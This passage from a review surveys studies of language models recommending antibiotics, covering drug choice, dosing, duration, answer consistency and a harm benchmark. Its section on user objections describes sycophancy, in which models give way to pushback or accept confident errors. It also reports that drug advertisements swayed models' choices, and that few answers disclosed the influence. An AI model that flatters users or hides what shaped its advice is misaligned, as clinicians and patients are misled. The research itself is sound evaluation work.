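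Several features of the design bias the comparison, though. The prompt included the severity signs that the rules later used to decide what was justified, so GPT-5.2 was given much the same recorded facts that were used for grading. A doctor who added a drug because the patient looked grey and clammy was marked as breaking the rules if nobody had written that down. Some facts from the first 24 hours may have entered the record after the doctor had prescribed, and each year's resistance summary included bacteria found later that year. The coverage figures come from the 158 patients with a usable culture, who are not typical of the rest.

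GPT-5.2 and the doctors chose identical drugs in 57 admissions (12%) and entirely different drugs in 345 (70%). In five admissions, GPT-5.2 recommended no antibiotic for a patient whom the doctors had treated. None of the five had a recorded sign of severe illness, but nobody can tell from old records whether withholding treatment would have been safe. Antonie and colleagues say that their results show agreement with a set of stewardship rules, not better care. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a current model, given local data, will choose broader first antibiotics than doctors do.

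### When the laboratory names the organism

Many hospitals now identify the organism after the first antibiotic dose but before the antibiogram is ready. The BCID2 panel, a commercial genetic test, checks a positive blood culture for 26 bacteria, seven yeasts and ten resistance genes. Results are ready about an hour after a technician has seen the organism under the microscope. Someone then has to choose a prescription, often at night, based on the organism and any resistance genes.

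In *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4 chatbot at this point in 43 consecutive cases at a veterans' hospital in Richmond, Virginia. They instructed the chatbot to reason step by step and uploaded local and national treatment guidelines. It prompted the user for the test result and at least three of six facts about the patient before it answered. They compared its advice with that of the hospital's stewardship team of two specialist pharmacists and two infection physicians. Other infection physicians, usually two per patient, reviewed the chart and rated both sets of advice.

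The chatbot read the test result correctly every time, while the team once selected the wrong *Klebsiella* species from a note template, an error that did not harm the patient. But evaluators rated only 63% of the chatbot's antibiotic recommendations optimal, compared with 94% of the team's. Across the ratings for naming the organism, choosing the treatment and adapting it to the patient, 13% of the chatbot's were "harmful" or "inadequate", compared with 4% of the team's.

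Those percentages correspond to 11 and three of 84 ratings. All 11 of the chatbot's bad ratings concerned treatment, and they came from eight of the 43 patients (19%). Two of the team's three bad ratings were for the template error, and the third was for not suggesting a treatment in case a probable contaminant turned out to be a real infection. The reported p-value of 0.047 is too low because it treats two ratings of the same patient as independent. The evaluators also knew which advice came from the chatbot.

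Tassone and colleagues sorted the harmful advice by cause. Some regimens did not cover all the bacteria, particularly when there were several or when one was resistant. Some had the wrong dose for patients with poor kidney function. Others were based on a mistaken idea of where the infection had started, or were too vague to act on. In 15 of the 43 patients (35%), the chatbot recommended a broader drug than necessary, which the evaluators counted as non-optimal but not harmful.

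The chatbot's advice on source control had a similar weakness. It nearly always mentioned that the source mattered, but in 10% of ratings its suggestions about which source to look for with the particular organism were inadequate, compared with 2% for the team. Advice to consider source control applies to almost every bloodstream infection, so it is more useful when it names the sites to check, such as the catheter and the heart valves for *Staphylococcus aureus*.

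The chatbot also rarely advised stopping antibiotics when that was the right decision. Skin bacteria often get into a blood sample as it is drawn, and when they grow in only one of four bottles, the patient usually has no infection. The chatbot was not given the number of positive bottles, so the researchers attribute part of this failure to missing information. The rest may come from a tendency to answer questions about a positive culture with advice on treating it.

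In Paris, GPT-4's first antibiotics were inadequate or harmful in 36% of patients. The Richmond researchers compare this with 19% for their chatbot. Guidelines and reasoning prompts could explain the lower rate, but so could differences in the patients, graders and questions, or chance, since each group had only about 40 patients.

### Sixty antibiograms and fourteen models

For *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios*, De Vito, Geremia and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 cases, six for each of ten types of infection, nearly all with a susceptibility report from a real bacterial strain. In September 2024 they put each case once to 14 chatbots, including free and paid versions of the same products. Nine specialists rated the 840 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and senior professors settled disagreements. The raters agreed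 well on drug choice (kappa 0.80) and moderately on dose and duration (about 0.65).

Their scale for rating the choice of drug had a separate category for overtreatment. Most earlier tests had counted such answers as either correct or merely imperfect.

| Drug choice | Answers | Correct | Overtreatment | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 models | 840 | 48.0% | 25.0% | 18.1% | 8.9% |
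| Gram-positive bacteria | 322 | 64.3% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| Gram-negative bacteria | 518 | 37.8% | 28.2% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Difficult-to-treat organisms | 294 | 42.9% | 3.4% | 35.0% | 18.7% |
| All other cases | 546 | 50.7% | 36.6% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT-o1 alone | 60 | 71.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 1.7% |

A laboratory stain divides most bacteria into two large groups, Gram-positive, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, and Gram-negative, such as *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. Gram-negative bacteria have an extra outer membrane that keeps many antibiotics out, and they often carry several resistance mechanisms at once. Treatment depends on recognising which mechanisms are present, and the models chose correctly barely half as often as they would need to for anyone to rely on them.

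The two rows on difficulty show that resistance changes the kind of mistake more than the number. The difficult-to-treat group included bacteria that resist carbapenems, which are often the last standard drugs available. For these organisms, the models chose a wrong or only partly correct drug in more than half of their answers but hardly ever overtreated, because few drugs are too broad for a bacterium that resists almost everything. For all the other organisms, the models seldom chose a drug that would fail, but more than a third of their answers were overtreatment.

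The ordinary cases therefore look reassuring to an individual doctor, because the patient would get better, but overtreatment harms the patient's gut bacteria and later patients. It was most common in pneumonia, at 60.7% of answers, followed by ear and eye infections, at 39.4%. Outright wrong choices were most common in abdominal infections, at 22.6%. Each figure rests on six cases, so one badly chosen scenario could shift it considerably.

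No doctors answered the 60 cases, so we don't know how a ward doctor would have scored. De Vito and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 50% of hospital antibiotic prescriptions may be inappropriate, often because doctors use broader drugs than necessary or misread susceptibility results. A model that overtreats a quarter of the time might therefore be no worse than the doctor it advises, though a specialist would expect better from both. The cases also left out allergies and drug interactions, so real patients would have been harder to prescribe for.

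Results varied widely between products. ChatGPT-o1 chose correctly in 43 of 60 cases and wrongly in one. This must have been the preview, since OpenAI had released no later version by that September. Google's free Gemini chose correctly in 19 and wrongly in 14. A doctor who had read that "AI" does well on antibiograms would not have known from that which product to use.

### A resistant *Klebsiella*, step by step

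An invented patient shows where such a choice goes wrong. A 61-year-old man with a long-term urinary catheter has fever and chills. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* grows in his urine and blood, and his kidneys work at about 40% of the normal rate. The laboratory reports:

| Drug | Result |
|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | resistant |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | resistant |
| Meropenem | resistant |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | resistant |
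| Aztreonam | resistant |
| Colistin | susceptible |

Colistin is a poor choice for this man, even though it is the only drug marked "susceptible", because it can injure his already failing kidneys and works less well than the alternatives. GPT-4 leaned towards colistin in the group's 2024 study.

A specialist instead looks at the pattern of resistance. Resistance to meropenem suggests that the bacterium makes an enzyme that destroys carbapenems. Avibactam blocks the most common of these enzymes, so ceftazidime-avibactam would normally still work. Here it does not, which suggests a metallo-enzyme. The laboratory can confirm this with a quick test.

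Metallo-enzymes destroy nearly all drugs related to penicillin, but not aztreonam. The report still lists this *Klebsiella* as resistant to aztreonam, probably because the bacterium also makes more ordinary enzymes that destroy the drug. Avibactam blocks those enzymes, so the specialist combines aztreonam with ceftazidime-avibactam, even though the report lists each as ineffective on its own. Cefiderocol is another good option if the laboratory can test it.

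The antibiogram does not list that answer, so the model has to infer the resistance mechanism from the susceptibility pattern and then choose a treatment for it. De Vito and colleagues found that the chatbots seldom proposed drugs missing from the susceptibility report, and the same tendency would rule out cefiderocol here.

Both drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so the dose has to fit his kidney function. Kidneys that fail in sepsis often recover within two days, so a dose reduced on the first evening may then be too small. Clinicians should also change the urinary catheter and check that nothing blocks the flow of urine. If they do this and the fever settles, about seven days of treatment is usually enough.

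Now suppose the report had listed every drug as "susceptible". Ceftriaxone would treat him well. Meropenem would also cure him, but De Vito's panel would have marked a chatbot's recommendation of it as overtreatment.

### Dose

The best models in De Vito's test usually gave a correct dose: ChatGPT-o1 in 58 of 60 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 55 and Perplexity Pro, a chatbot that searches the web, in 54. Free Gemini gave a correct dose in 60% of cases and too low a dose in 27%. In a serious infection, too low a dose can be as bad as a wrong drug. The raters found one invented regimen, also from Gemini, which was an implausible schedule of ceftazidime-avibactam for an *E. coli* infection of a heart valve.

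Standard doses appear in thousands of documents, so a model has many chances to learn them. Adjusting the dose for a patient who needs a different one is harder. Wrong doses for patients with poor kidney function were one of the four causes of harmful advice in Richmond.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, measured both tasks in 331 patients with pneumonia at two Beijing hospitals. Two respiratory physicians decided the right regimen for each patient. The score was F1, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the recommended drugs that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right drugs that the model recommended:

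F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct regimen has two drugs and the model's answer includes one of them plus one incorrect drug, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. When the researchers also scored dosing, a drug counted as correct only if its dose, frequency and route matched too.

On 70 test patients from the first hospital, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.49 for drug choice and 0.41 when dosing was included. Its scores rose to 0.81 and 0.75 when the researchers also gave it the five most similar past patients with their treatment, passages from pneumonia guidelines, and physicians' rules on doses and contraindications. GPT-4o's score for drug choice rose from 0.29 to 0.77.

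Removing each kind of information in turn lowered the score with dosing from 0.75 to 0.59 without the similar patients, 0.65 without the physicians' rules, and 0.71 without the guidelines. The past patients contributed most to the gain, and they mainly show a model how doctors at that hospital prescribe. Much of the apparently poor inference by the models alone may therefore be due to missing information about local habits. The second hospital's results also suggest this. The full system scored higher there (0.86 for the drugs), and 72% of the prescriptions were for a single class of antibiotics, the quinolones, which makes the right answer easier to guess.

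The system still did worse in patients with liver or kidney impairment (0.71 against 0.79 in the others), although 70 patients are too few to be sure of that difference. Physicians reviewed 45 of its errors and judged 43 safe but not ideal. The two that could have been dangerous both involved liver or kidney function. The researchers could not test weight-based doses because they lacked reliable records of body weight.

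### Duration, and when to stop

In De Vito's comparison, the free version of Gemini was the worst model at choosing drugs but the best at choosing treatment duration. 75% of its duration recommendations were appropriate, compared with 73% for Perplexity Pro and 70% for ChatGPT-o1. However, Gemini also recommended courses that were too short more often than any other model, in 18% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended courses that were too long in 42% of cases.

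A plausible reason is that choosing a duration depends less on reasoning about the bacterium than on which studies a model has learned from. De Vito's group gave a similar explanation for GPT-4's long courses in 2024. The right duration also depends on source control, and a written case may not make clear whether anyone has done it.

ChatGPT-o1 chose the correct drug in 72% of cases, the correct dose in 97% and the correct duration in 70%. If these were unrelated, the rates would multiply, as with the steps in Paris, and even this model, the best of autumn 2024, would have written a fully correct prescription in only about 49% of cases. Most of its errors would have been a drug or a course that went beyond what the patient needed.

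### Do reasoning models close the gap?

ChatGPT-o1's lead suggests that the weakness came from answering too quickly, and that models which work through a problem first will overcome it. There is good evidence for part of this. On the same 60 cases, o1 was correct in 43 and GPT-4o, from the same company, in 32. GPT-4o overtreated in 15 cases and o1 in six. In the 21 cases with difficult-to-treat organisms, o1 chose correctly in 14 and GPT-4o in nine. These cases most resemble that of the man with the resistant *Klebsiella*, where the answer takes several steps to reach, so it makes sense that reasoning would help.

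De Vito and colleagues attribute o1's lead to its reasoning, but also to better training data and fine-tuning, and their test could not separate these effects. Some of the lead will also be luck, since o1 was the best of 14 models. On duration, o1 did no better than models that answered without reasoning first.

Prompting an older model to reason helps less. Chiu's group and Tassone's group both told GPT-4 to reason step by step, and both still recorded harmful advice. Such a prompt can make the model write out intermediate steps, but those steps may still be wrong.

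GPT-5.2's good result in Bucharest is not clear evidence for reasoning either. The researchers limited each answer to 800 tokens (about 600 words), which left little room to work through a case. The local resistance data in the prompt and the close match between the prompt and the grading rules may explain more of the result.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support*. The current version of their paper uses Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model small enough to run inside a hospital, with its reasoning mode on throughout. The test set was 123 real antibiotic cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, scored from 0 to 1.

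| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | Score on 123 antibiotic cases |
|---|---|
| As released | 0.748 |
| With passages from the hospital's antibiotic guidance | 0.819 |
| After further training on that guidance and on patient records | 0.862 |
| After the further training, and with the passages | 0.895 |

The guidance added 0.071 to the model's score and the extra training added more, so the model lacked more than reasoning. On 100 general diagnostic puzzles from the medical journal *JAMA*, however, retrieving antibiotic guidance lowered the score of the model without extra training from 0.509 to 0.467, probably because the passages were irrelevant.

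These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the language model that graded the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also wrote the training examples. This favors a model trained to answer as it does. Li and colleagues also did not test a version with the reasoning switched off, so their results show that reasoning was not enough, but not how much it contributed.

The largest test of current models on prescribing covers all drugs, not only antibiotics. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions built from the records of 584 US hospital patients. Each question gives the patient's history and everything recorded up to a particular moment, including laboratory results, scans and earlier prescriptions. The model must then pick out what the doctors ordered, including dose and route, from a list that also contains five wrong options. Another model wrote the wrong options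 by changing one fact in the reasoning behind a right one, so an option might, for example, suit the patient if she had no penicillin allergy. A physician who checked 95 of the wrong options found none appropriate and three debatable.

The best of 16 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs in 46.1% of questions. One extra or missing drug counted as a failure. On the F1 score, which gives partial credit, Gemini reached 77 out of 100 and GPT-4o reached 59, although GPT-4o scores over 89% on the licensing-style questions of MedQA. The 18-point difference is real progress, but it coincided with about two years of other improvements as well as the introduction of models that reason. OpenAI has released GPT-6 and its successors since Chen and colleagues ran their test.

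Chen and colleagues sorted typical mistakes by the strongest models into two kinds. Either the model missed a fact stated outright in the record, or it had the observations but did not draw the clinical conclusion from them. Scores were lower for decisions late in a hospital stay, when the record is longest. For patients with infections, this is when doctors should be narrowing the antibiotic, switching it to tablets or stopping it.

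## Whether the same question gets the same answer

De Vito and colleagues gave each chatbot their 60 cases once, so ChatGPT-o1's 43 correct drug choices don't show whether it would make the same choices if asked again. Two answers to the same question almost never match word for word, and most differences are harmless. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, counted two answers as inconsistent only if the difference could change the interpretation or what the patient did next. For the woman with the infected catheter, such a difference could be a different drug, a dose too high for her kidneys, or a plan that no longer mentions removing the catheter.

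A chatbot's advice can change when a doctor enters the same prompt again, when two doctors describe the patient in different words, when someone adds a detail irrelevant to treatment, or when the user objects to the first answer. These changes have different causes.

### Ten doctors, one patient

Suppose a chatbot answers a case correctly nine times in ten, and each answer is independent of the others. If two doctors ask about the patient, both get the right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For ten doctors the probability is

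0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about 65% of the time, at least one of the ten gets wrong advice.

For a chatbot with an average score of 90%, that 35% is the worst case. If the chatbot always answered the same nine cases in ten correctly and always got the tenth wrong, its average would still be 90%, but all ten doctors would get the right answer for 90% of patients. Real chatbots probably answer some cases consistently and others inconsistently, so the true figure lies somewhere between 35% and 90%, but the accuracy score alone is not enough to determine where.

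The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match. If a chatbot recommends cefazolin three times and vancomycin once, three of the six possible pairs match, and the agreement is 50%. Some matches happen by chance, especially when one answer is very common. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

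Neither measure shows whether the answers are correct. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) put 200 licensing-style questions to Gemma 2, a small Google model, in five prompt styles. On 77 of them (38.5%), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times. A doctor who asked again to check the answer could easily mistake a repeated wrong answer for confirmation.

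### The same prompt, entered again

In the 2023 exchange about cryptococcal meningitis in *ChatGPT and mycosis*, the second answer left out liposomal amphotericin B, which is often the best substitute when a patient cannot tolerate standard amphotericin B, as this patient could not. The liposomal form carries the same drug in tiny fat particles, which makes it less harmful to the kidneys. A doctor who saw only the second answer might have chosen a weaker drug.

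A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary mainly because it samples words at random, and rounding differences on busy servers can add to the variation. *Evaluating AI performance in infectious disease education* tested five chatbots twice, 24 hours apart, on 160 questions from 20 infection cases. ChatGPT's score, using GPT-3.5, fell from 75% to 50% for bacterial meningitis and from 88.9% to 66.7% for necrotizing fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Each drop was about two questions. Microsoft Copilot's scores hardly changed.

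In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked each of six chatbots the same questions about antibiotic doses three times between July and September 2025. The questions concerned three invented patients with failing kidneys, two of them children on a machine that continuously cleans the blood. One investigator entered all the prompts, using a new browser session each time. The researchers measured the variation in daily dose as a percentage of the lowest dose, so 100% means the highest dose was double the lowest.

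| Chatbot | Matching pairs of answers (out of 3) | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 2.25 | 50% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 263% |
| Copilot | 1.5 | 126% |
| Gemini | 0.75 | 248% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 0.5 | 469% |
| Claude | 0.25 | 108% |

ChatGPT's highest dose was, on average, nearly six times its lowest (a 469% difference). Too little of these antibiotics can fail to control the infection, and too much cefepime, one of the two drugs tested, can damage the brain. ChatGPT did not acknowledge uncertainty in any of the 18 answers the researchers checked, while Claude did in all 18 of its own.

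Each row is based on one investigator and three patients, and the researchers chose cases with little published evidence. A model has no dominant answer to reproduce in such cases, so its doses probably vary much less for ordinary patients.

The largest of these tests on recent models used 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that a hospital's specialist board had discussed. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave each case to four models, four times each. The models had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests, so a mismatch meant a different treatment plan, not just different wording. Pairs of answers matched 67.8% of the time for GPT-4o, 74.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.5% for GPT-5.2 and 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. ChatGPT may have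 added to GPT-5.2's variation, because it automatically sends some questions to a faster version of the model and others to a slower one, without telling the user.

Consistency also varies from patient to patient. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* asked GPT-4 about each of its cancer patients three times and found a median kappa of 0.51, with a range from 0.12 for one patient to 1.0 for another. Answers to simple questions seem to be steadier. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, 14 of 16 answers to patients' questions about a rare pelvic condition in men kept the same accuracy rating four days later.

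### The same case in other words

Rewording a case description can change a language model's advice even when the meaning stays the same to a doctor. Each word in the prompt affects the probabilities of the words in the answer, so this can happen even if the software always picks the most probable word.

Answers can also change with the language of the question. *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same dental cases in English and Georgian. For an infected gum around a partly erupted tooth, with signs of illness beyond the mouth, Gemini recommended amoxicillin in English, but in Georgian it recommended co-amoxiclav, which kills a wider range of bacteria than the guideline calls for. ChatGPT also chose co-amoxiclav in Georgian, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The models may have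 learned from fewer Georgian medical texts, or from texts that reflect different prescribing habits.

People who type in the same case also differ in what they enter. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* measured this with online symptom checkers, which are not LLMs. Agreement between testers on the most likely condition had a kappa of 0.49 when they could enter written cases as they liked, and 0.72 when the researchers restricted their entries. A fixed form for allergies, kidney results and catheters might reduce the same problem with chatbots.

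Some rewording improves the advice. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, on 20 models. A brief safety reminder in the prompt cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. If the reminder added no medical facts, the models already had the information to avoid some of those choices but did not use it until prompted.

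### Details that should not matter

A language model has no separate step for discarding irrelevant facts. If its training texts often mention a kind of patient or product together with a certain treatment, mentioning one in the prompt can make the other more likely in the answer.

Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient profiles and identical clinical details, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. Across 1.7 million recommendations, the models sometimes changed the urgency, tests or treatment because of the patient's social or demographic background.

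Mahmud Omar, the first author of that study, also led "Ad-verse Effects", an experiment with drug advertisements that *The Lancet Digital Health* published on 11 November 2026. The team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written cases, with or without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

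The size of the effect depended on the company. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary, reports a rise of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three newest Claude models tested. When the models explained their choice in free text, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other answers.

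The advertisements mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments, and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A grader who checked each answer against a guideline would therefore not have noticed the shift. Antibiotic choices could be particularly vulnerable, because narrow-spectrum and broad-spectrum drugs often both cure the patient. In many scenario tests, the broad-spectrum drug would count as correct, even though a shift towards it would promote resistance.

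The researchers put the advertisement into the prompt. Companies such as OpenAI have begun to show advertising in their chatbots, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026). An advertisement shown beside the answer cannot affect the answer in this way if its text is never passed to the model. The study also did not test whether the changed recommendations affected what doctors prescribed.

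### When the user objects

A chatbot may also change its answer because the user disagrees with it, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on human preferences, since people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. Another is that the chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, so an objection makes an apology and a new answer more likely, whether or not the objection is sound.

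Antibiotics do not work against viruses, but patients with viral illnesses often ask for them, and some doctors give in. Casaroto, Marra and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement on the prescription of antimicrobial drugs*, note that certain doctors overestimate how much their patients expect these drugs and prescribe them to keep the relationship good. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested were usually right about whether to give an antibiotic, but no patient argued with them. To test whether pressure changes a model's answer, researchers could add a second message, such as "antibiotics always clear this up for me", and count how often the model still advises against antibiotics.

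Some evidence suggests that less pressure than this can change an answer. Hambrick and colleagues asked each chatbot to explain how it had arrived at its dose, without objecting to anything, and the chatbot sometimes changed its answer.

Other experiments put a mistake in the prompt. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a test of 20 models, which accepted errors more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media conversations. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. Models may therefore be less likely to challenge a doctor's confident mistake than a patient's request, although accepting an error in the first message differs from giving way in an argument.

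Chatbots can also stick to a wrong answer. In the Liverpool test, ChatGPT sometimes kept giving unsafe advice after repeated corrections. Whether a chatbot changes its answer when challenged is therefore weak evidence of whether the user is right.

### Doctors disagree too

A common reply to these findings is that doctors are inconsistent too, and two studies support this. Harris, Luintel and colleagues (2026), in *Infection-embedded penicillin allergy de-labelling delivers immediate antimicrobial stewardship gains*, asked 16 infection specialists to choose treatment in 20 written cases of patients with a penicillin allergy label. In ten of the cases, no treatment got half of the votes, and kappa was 0.28. Bystritsky, Gruenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-rater reliability assessment of antibiotic prescription quality*, had 13 infection experts judge ten real prescriptions. Only one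 expert approved of one prescription, and all 13 approved of another. Kappa was 0.53 for definitive therapy but only 0.12 for empirical therapy, which is given before the organism is known.

Casaroto and colleagues had two specialists from the same hospital judge 177 intensive care prescriptions. The specialists agreed on 125 (71%), but because both approved most prescriptions, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about (0.71 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.37 using the unrounded figures.

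Doctors also give different answers to the same question, so it is fairer to compare a chatbot's consistency with theirs. In *A computed tomography based survey study*, surgeons decided three times whether to operate on the same pelvic fractures. The kappa for agreement among each surgeon's own decisions was 0.58 for experienced surgeons and 0.51 for the others. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, obstetricians read written versions of emergencies they had once managed, and chose the treatment they had given in 82% of cases (kappa 0.75). For colleagues' cases, their choice matched the treatment given in only 48%.

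The four cancer models tested by Jo and colleagues had kappas of 0.43 to 0.74 for agreement between their own repeated answers. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but these models seem to repeat their answers about as reliably as the surgeons and somewhat less reliably than the obstetricians, who may have remembered their patients. An occasional change of answer is therefore not enough to reject a chatbot.

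The fact that doctors also disagree is a weaker defence when the model's answers are far apart. Most specialists who disagree about a first antibiotic are choosing between defensible options, but a sixfold range of doses for one patient almost certainly includes some that would harm her. However, no doctors answered Hambrick's dosing questions, so it is unknown how much their doses would have varied.

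Hospitals can also reduce disagreement between doctors through discussion and shared guidelines. Bystritsky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement between experts judging antibiotics rose from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.34 after discussion, and to 0.74 when they all applied the same guidelines. Doctors who ask a chatbot separately do not have that discussion unless they compare answers.

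Consistent answers also carry a risk when many doctors rely on one chatbot. If specialists disagree about a patient, one of them may spot another's mistake. A chatbot that is always wrong about a certain kind of patient would give the same bad advice to every doctor who asked, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

### What lower randomness and repeated questions can fix

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes answers more alike. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated licensing-style questions at several temperatures. These are the results for one small medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B:

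| Temperature | Average accuracy | Same right answer practically every time | Same wrong answer practically every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71.7% | 66% of questions | 23% of questions |
| 0.7 | 70.1% | 47% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 48% | 13% |

The lowest temperature setting barely improved accuracy, but it made both right and wrong answers more consistent. Consistency at a low temperature also differs between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as a described person would, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale similar to kappa, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. Jo and colleagues point out that doctors who use the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps cannot change the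 temperature.

A user can also ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If the model is right 90% of the time and its answers are independent, the majority of five answers is right 99% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting improves accuracy on cases the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others.

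Taking the most frequent answer made little difference in the cancer test. Jo and colleagues left out the cases in which two treatments tied for most frequent, and these were probably among the harder ones. In the last column of the table, those ties count as misses.

| Match with the specialist board | One answer (average of four rounds) | Most frequent answer, ties left out | Most frequent answer, ties as misses |
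|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9% | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3% | 66.3% | 60.7% |

The true gain lies between the values in the last two columns and is at most a few points. The board chose chemotherapy for 72% of the patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have been perfectly consistent and matched the board about as often as the best model did.

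If a chatbot recommends three different drugs in three attempts, the doctor has good reason to call a specialist, but three identical recommendations are only mildly reassuring. At a temperature of 1.0, the small medical model was right on about 79% of the questions it answered the same way practically every time, and on about 59% of the others.

Asking several chatbots has a similar limit. In 17 of the 107 cancer cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five leading models favoured the same familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient.

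Neither remedy prevents changes caused by rewording, irrelevant details or pressure, because the model receives a different input. In four of the comparisons in the advertising experiment, a model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Repeating either prompt alone would have shown perfect consistency, so the advertisement's influence appeared only because the researchers ran each case both ways.

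## Harmful and missing advice from current systems, with and without a doctor

Recommending something that harms the patient is an error of commission, and leaving out something the patient needs is an error of omission. A doctor who reads a chatbot's plan for the woman with the infected catheter might notice a drug that does not suit her. But if the plan never mentions removing the catheter, nothing in it would alert the doctor to the omission.

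The antibiotic studies found many omissions, such as the tests GPT-4 left out in Maillard's Paris study. But few of the researchers listed beforehand everything a good plan should contain, so most could not measure how often something vital was missing. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, drew up such lists for 100 cases from across medicine. The July 2026 revision compares 20 LLMs and four clinical search tools, and adds a randomised study of 101 doctors.

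### From a doctor's question to a graded answer

The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the chart. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 of these exchanges and picked 149 candidates. They changed ages, laboratory values and other incidental facts to prevent anyone from identifying the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten fields, including infectious diseases. The cases keep some of the clutter of real requests, although the researchers added details where a case was too sparse to judge.

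For each case, a language model proposed 20 changes, such as an extra item of medical history. Specialists chose ten that changed how the case read but not what the patient needed. This gave 1,000 variants in addition to the 100 original cases.

Wu and colleagues next asked eight LLMs to suggest both suitable and unsuitable actions for every case. Merging duplicates reduced the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 specific actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings.

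A rating of 7 to 9 means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mark actions that could go either way. Errors are severe for actions rated 9 or 1, moderate for 8 or 2, and mild for 7 or 3. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, and otherwise counts as moderate. The physicians' ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the suitable and unsuitable actions.

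The system under test reads a case and writes a plan in prose. A Google model picks out the actions in the plan and matches them to the physicians' list, and another Google model checks the matches. Wu and colleagues compared this automatic grader with three physicians on 1,410 labels and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78).

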